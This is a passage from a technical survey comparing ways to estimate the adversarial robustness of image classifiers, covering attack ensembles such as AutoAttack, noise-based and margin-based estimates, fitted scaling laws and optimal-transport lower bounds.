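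One can estimate the robust error by computing D for every test image and taking the fraction with D ≤ ε. This requires the network's predictions on noisy copies but no gradients. A thousand copies determine an error rate of 1% to within about a third of its value, and this uncertainty changes D by only about 5%. Treating the boundary as flat also explains why ordinary networks fail so completely at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the entries of the vector perpendicular to the boundary look Gaussian, an ℓ2 distance of 0.159 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.159/(0.80√3,072), or only about 0.9/255.

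One part of the argument needs no assumption about the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, among all error regions with a given probability under Gaussian noise, a half-space lies farthest from the typical noisy point. For any classifier whatever, then,

share of noisy images within ε of an error ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(error rate in noise) + ε/σ ).

If the error rate on noisy images is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least 9% of those images have an error within a distance of 0.1, and at least half have one within 0.23. Ford and colleagues used the median-distance version of the bound and found that five networks, one of them adversarially trained, came close to it. The curve has the same shape as the averaging classifier's, Φ(ε − s), and the error rate without an attack again determines the whole curve. But this curve describes attacks on noisy images. For clean images, which matter in practice,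 the flat boundary remains an assumption.

### Linear growth at very small budgets

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) argued in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* that the boundary error, the amount an attack adds to the standard error, grows in proportion to ε when ε is small.

Let Δ be the gap between the two largest of a network's class scores, which are called logits. For small perturbations the logits change almost linearly, so an attack closes the gap at some rate c per unit of ε, and the answer flips once ε exceeds Δ/c. The rate differs between images, but Cubuk and colleagues replaced it with its average over the data set. This gives

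boundary error ≈ P(Δ ≤ cε) ≈ Ccε,

where C is the density of gaps at zero. It remains to show that C is positive. If the logits were independent random numbers, the density of the gap between the largest and the j-th largest would behave like Δ^(j−2) near zero, which is a constant for j = 2. Real logits are not independent, but the measured gaps between the top two had the predicted form. Looking only at the second class was also reasonable, since it was the class that overtook the first in more than 95% of successful one-step attacks with budgets below 50/255.

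The measured boundary errors of many networks, from linear classifiers to the best ImageNet models of the time, followed a power law Aε^B at small attack budgets ε. The exponent B was between 0.9 and 1.3, even for a network that had memorized random labels. The law held only over a narrow range of budgets, up to 1/255 for a CIFAR-10 network and below 0.2/255 on ImageNet, where the attack already added 10 to 25 percentage points of error. At larger budgets the curves flattened. A one-step attack aimed at the least likely class gave exponents between 1.8 and 2.5, so the exponent depends on the attack as well as on the network.

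The common exponent is less remarkable than it looks, because the boundary error starts out linear whenever margins have a smooth distribution with nonzero density at zero. For the averaging classifier with ‖μ‖ = 2 and α = 1, a power law drawn through the exact values at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 has an exponent of 1.2, well inside the observed range. Everything specific to a network is in the slope Cc, which has to be measured on the trained network.

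Gaps can help rank images within a network by how likely they are to survive attack, but gaps alone can rank networks in the wrong order. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks had smaller gaps, many of them close to zero, yet their error under attack was 58.5%, against 100% for the ordinary ones. In terms of the formula, the adversarially trained networks had a larger C, but their c must have been much smaller. Within a single adversarially trained network, images with large gaps did survive attack more often.

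Cubuk and colleagues also trained networks with an extra loss term that widens the gaps. This helped against white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients, but not significantly against black-box attacks, which take their perturbations from another network. The difference suggests that the training partly made the gradients less useful for attacks instead of moving the decision boundary farther from the inputs.

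### Attack ensembles and whole curves

AutoAttack is still the standard set of attacks for CIFAR-10. It runs four in turn: two versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one perturbation budget per norm.

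In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose measuring robust accuracy across the whole range of perturbation budgets ε. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on each image. The size of that perturbation is the image's distance, and the share of images with distances at or below ε is the error under attack at ε, so one set of distances gives the whole curve. Running several such attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image tightens the estimate. They built ensembles of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network, and tested them on 30 published defences with 1,000 images each.

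AutoAttack needed between about 190 and 7,000 queries per image on the 13 defences held out from the design of the ensembles. It needs fewer queries on weak models because it can stop work on an image as soon as one attack succeeds. At the standard budgets, the two methods nearly agreed for ℓ∞, where AutoAttack found 0.2 percentage points more errors on average. For ℓ2, the largest ensemble found at least as many errors on all 13 models, and 1.5 points more on average. The greatest difference was on an ImageNet model, where AutoAttack put the error at 79.7% and the ensemble put it at 84.5%. Close agreement between attacks is encouraging, but they share many ideas and could miss the same errors. The ensemble uses only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients.

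The defences' rankings depended heavily on the attack budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied an ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. They saw only one pair of ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the standard budget, so most of the ℓ∞ ranking changes presumably happen at smaller budgets, where differences in standard error still affect the order.

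The choice of norm matters even more. The CIFAR-10 model with the best ℓ∞ curve had an error of about 33% at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and about 92% at the standard ℓ1 budget of 12. A leaderboard figure for one norm is therefore a poor guide to error under another, as the linear theory suggests, since each norm has a different dual norm.

Curves also let evaluators stop early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, more queries cannot reverse the order, because they can only lower the new curve. Scionis and colleagues sensibly suggest rejecting the new model at that point. But the older model's true curve may also be lower than the measured one, so the comparison holds only for the attacks used.

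### Weak losses, faulty code and misleading gradients

Most attacks maximize the cross-entropy loss, and they can fail because a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, its answer is right and the loss is 0.92. The loss falls to 0.80 if the network gives the true class 0.45 and one other class 0.50, but its answer is then wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains a theoretical argument that this mismatch makes common attacks overestimate robustness. Attacks that aim at each wrong class in turn tend to give more accurate estimates.

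Reducing an attack's computation also weakens it, though often only slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a shortened AutoAttack that omits the boundary search and takes 40 steps instead of the standard 100. The paper reports accuracies about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

Faulty attack code can make a vulnerable model look robust without any sign of trouble. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes AttackBench, a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks under the same limit on queries. AttackBench plots the model's accuracy under each attack against the perturbation size, and scores the attack by how close its curve comes to the best curve that all the attacks together achieve. A perfect score is 100%. One popular form of projected gradient descent scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and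 26% in another. Such differences often come from small details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some implementations also crashed or mishandled the class labels.

Misleading gradients are harder to notice because the attack code works as intended. A defence may process the image in a way that makes the gradient vanish or point in useless directions, so the search stalls even though adversarial examples remain close by. Ford and colleagues tested a series of such defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression, random resizing and reduced colour depth, all of which other researchers had already broken. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have exposed them. However, the test can also fail a defence that works. An adversarially trained MNIST network, whose decision boundary is far from flat, resisted small perturbations better but did no better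 in noise.

### Predicting a strong attack from a weak one

If an attack with few steps could predict the outcome of one with many, large collections of models would be much easier to screen. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, using 42 pretrained image networks with a linear classifier added to each. They fixed the perturbation budget at an ℓ2 length of 0.25 and changed only the number of projected gradient descent steps, from 10 to 200.

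For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the share of initially correct images that survived fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, while for another transformer it fell by only 2 percentage points. Across networks, the survival rate after 10 steps did not predict the size of the later drop (rank correlation −0.006).

A different number from the same cheap attack did much better. Let M be the gap between the true class and its closest rival on the clean image, and let L = ε‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient of that gap. If the network were linear, the worst perturbation would lower the gap by exactly L, just as in the closed form for a linear classifier, and the image would survive when M/L exceeds 1. In a real network the gap left after the attack, divided by L, is

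M/L − 1 + κ − ρ.

Here κ is the amount by which a single step falls short of the linear prediction. ρ, which Huang and colleagues call drift, is the further drop from an iterative attack after that step. Both are measured in units of L and are zero for a linear classifier. A large drift means that the surface is curved and that searching further makes the attack stronger.

The median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the loss of survival between 10 and 200 steps. When Huang and colleagues grouped related networks, the uncertainty interval ran from 0.42 to 0.95, so the link is real but its strength is uncertain. Survival fell by at least 20 points in 17 of the 42 networks. Choosing the 11 networks with the largest drift for the 200-step attack found 11 of those 17, while choosing 11 by survival rate found 5, about as many as a random choice would. Choosing by drift saves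 computation because the 200-step attack took 41 GPU-hours and the 10-step attack took 2.

Drift predicts which networks need a closer look, but it does not predict their error. Nearly all the networks were also trained in the ordinary way. Four adversarially trained networks that Huang and colleagues examined lost no accuracy at this budget, so the method does little to distinguish among the models for which robustness figures matter most. It also gives no information about larger perturbations. The linear law of Cubuk and colleagues would extrapolate from one perturbation size to another, but only at budgets far below the usual ones. The crossing curves on the leaderboards show how badly a simple extrapolation can go wrong.

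### Fitted scaling laws

All of these methods require a trained network. The closest thing to a formula for a network that hasn't been trained yet is a scaling law, a curve fitted to the results of many training runs.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the loss on test images, which mixes performance with and without an attack, by

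loss = A/N^a + B(1 + F)^u / D^b + E(1 + F)^v,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and F the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much the artificial images differ statistically from real ones. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the data set grows, while the third is a floor that only better images can lower. A separate fit converts loss into accuracy.

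The fitted law helped the researchers choose network and data sizes, and their best network lowered the error under AutoAttack to 26%, from the previous record of about 29%. The law also predicts that the robust error at 8/255 would level off near 10% even with perfect images and unlimited size. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the best network used.

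In a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people also misclassify about 10% of the attacked images, because the perturbation changed what the picture seems to show. The usual definition of robust error is flawed because it includes such images, which consistent attacks are designed to exclude. The match with the law's figure is suggestive, but it may be partly luck because the law doesn't model human vision.

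The floor is also the least tested part of the law. The fit was checked by leaving out the images from two of the seven generators, but both had an image quality within the range of the other five, so the check tested only interpolation. The floor applies to a network of unlimited size trained on perfect images, which is far from any network that was trained.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already fitted laws of this kind and found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also struggled to reproduce some of the best published results exactly, which limits how precise any such law can be. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) has comparable curves for certified accuracy in networks whose output can change only at a limited rate. There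 too, each doubling of the data helped less than the one before unless the network also grew.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the success rate of attacks, in percent, as 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(parameters). That rate is an average over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, without any search for the worst case, so it does not measure robust error. The formula also reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and gives negative rates beyond that, so it cannot be extrapolated to very large models.

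### Lower bounds from the data alone

Another line of work ignores the network altogether and computes how well any classifier could possibly do. The starting point is the fact, used earlier for the hidden linear rule, that no classifier can be right under attack about both of two inputs of different classes within 2ε of each other. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned it into an exact formula for two equally likely classes:

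smallest possible robust error = (1 − T)/2.

T is an optimal transport cost, the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when each input of one class is paired with an input of the other. If each class has five images and at most two pairs can be within 2ε, T is 3/5 and every classifier makes at least two mistakes on the ten images. For Gaussian classes, the adversary's best strategy is to shift each class by a fixed vector towards the other, and the formula gives the optimum Φ(−r/2) that Dan and colleagues used as their benchmark.

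For real images, the bound has to be computed from a sample. Bhagoji and colleagues computed bounds for pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared them with the errors of the best robust networks. The gap widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. This is at least as much a sign of a weak bound as of the difficulty of robust classification on CIFAR-10, which was their interpretation. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, two photographs form a close pair only if no colour value differs by more than 16/255, and few photographs of different objects are that similar. The bound is therefore close to zero, while the networks have errors of 26% or more.

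Small samples weaken the bound further. The best classifier for a sample can adapt to that sample, so the computed minimum is, on average, a valid but loose lower bound on the true one. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) studies the same problem with up to 5,000 images per class and notes that a bound of zero is implausible at high budgets. It replaces each image with a small Gaussian cloud, which gives positive bounds over a wider range of budgets, but these bounds depend on the width of the clouds, and the right width for photographs is unknown. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) avoids samples by using general properties of the class distributions, such as their moments and tails, but applying this approach to images requires establishing those properties for them.

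Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved central limit theorems for the random error in the sample value, using a model in which the adversary is penalized for moving inputs. For large samples, the computed risk is approximately Gaussian around its own expected value. They had to smooth the data first to centre the result on the true value. Results like these could eventually supply error bars for transport bounds, but they would not close the gap between those bounds and what networks achieve.

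### Inputs, errors and costs compared

| Method | Needs | Estimate of robust error can be | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ensemble | trained network, test images | too low | up to 12,000 passes per image |
| Flat boundary | answers on noisy images | too low or too high | about 1,000 passes per image and noise level |
| Gap and gradient | logits and one gradient per image | too low or too high | a few passes per image |
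| Scaling law | many trained and attacked networks | too low or too high | the training runs |
| Transport bound | labelled images | too low | one large pairing problem |
| Gaussian equations | law of the data, α, training method | too low or too high | solving for a few numbers |

An attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial error of one network, and the bound is often close to the true error, at least for adversarially trained networks under ℓ∞. A transport bound is a lower bound for every possible classifier and is usually far below the error of any of them. Scaling laws inherit a bias from the attack used to fit them. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted theirs to a 40-step attack that gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack, so their law probably predicts errors about a point too low, before counting any extrapolation error.

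The methods also differ in how well they cover future attacks. A better search algorithm can overturn a result from an attack ensemble, whereas transport bounds, the isoperimetric inequality and the closed form ε‖θ‖_q for a linear classifier already account for every perturbation within the budget. But all of these apply only to perturbations measured in a chosen norm. No row of the table covers a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign unless someone runs an attack of exactly that kind.

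Only the last three rows apply to models that have not yet been trained. Of these, the Gaussian equations give the most detailed predictions, such as how the error changes with the training budget, but they apply only to linear models and to data unlike photographs. The scaling law applies to deep networks and real photographs, as long as the architecture, the training method and the budget of 8/255 stay the same. If any of these changes, refitting the law requires training and attacking a new series of networks.
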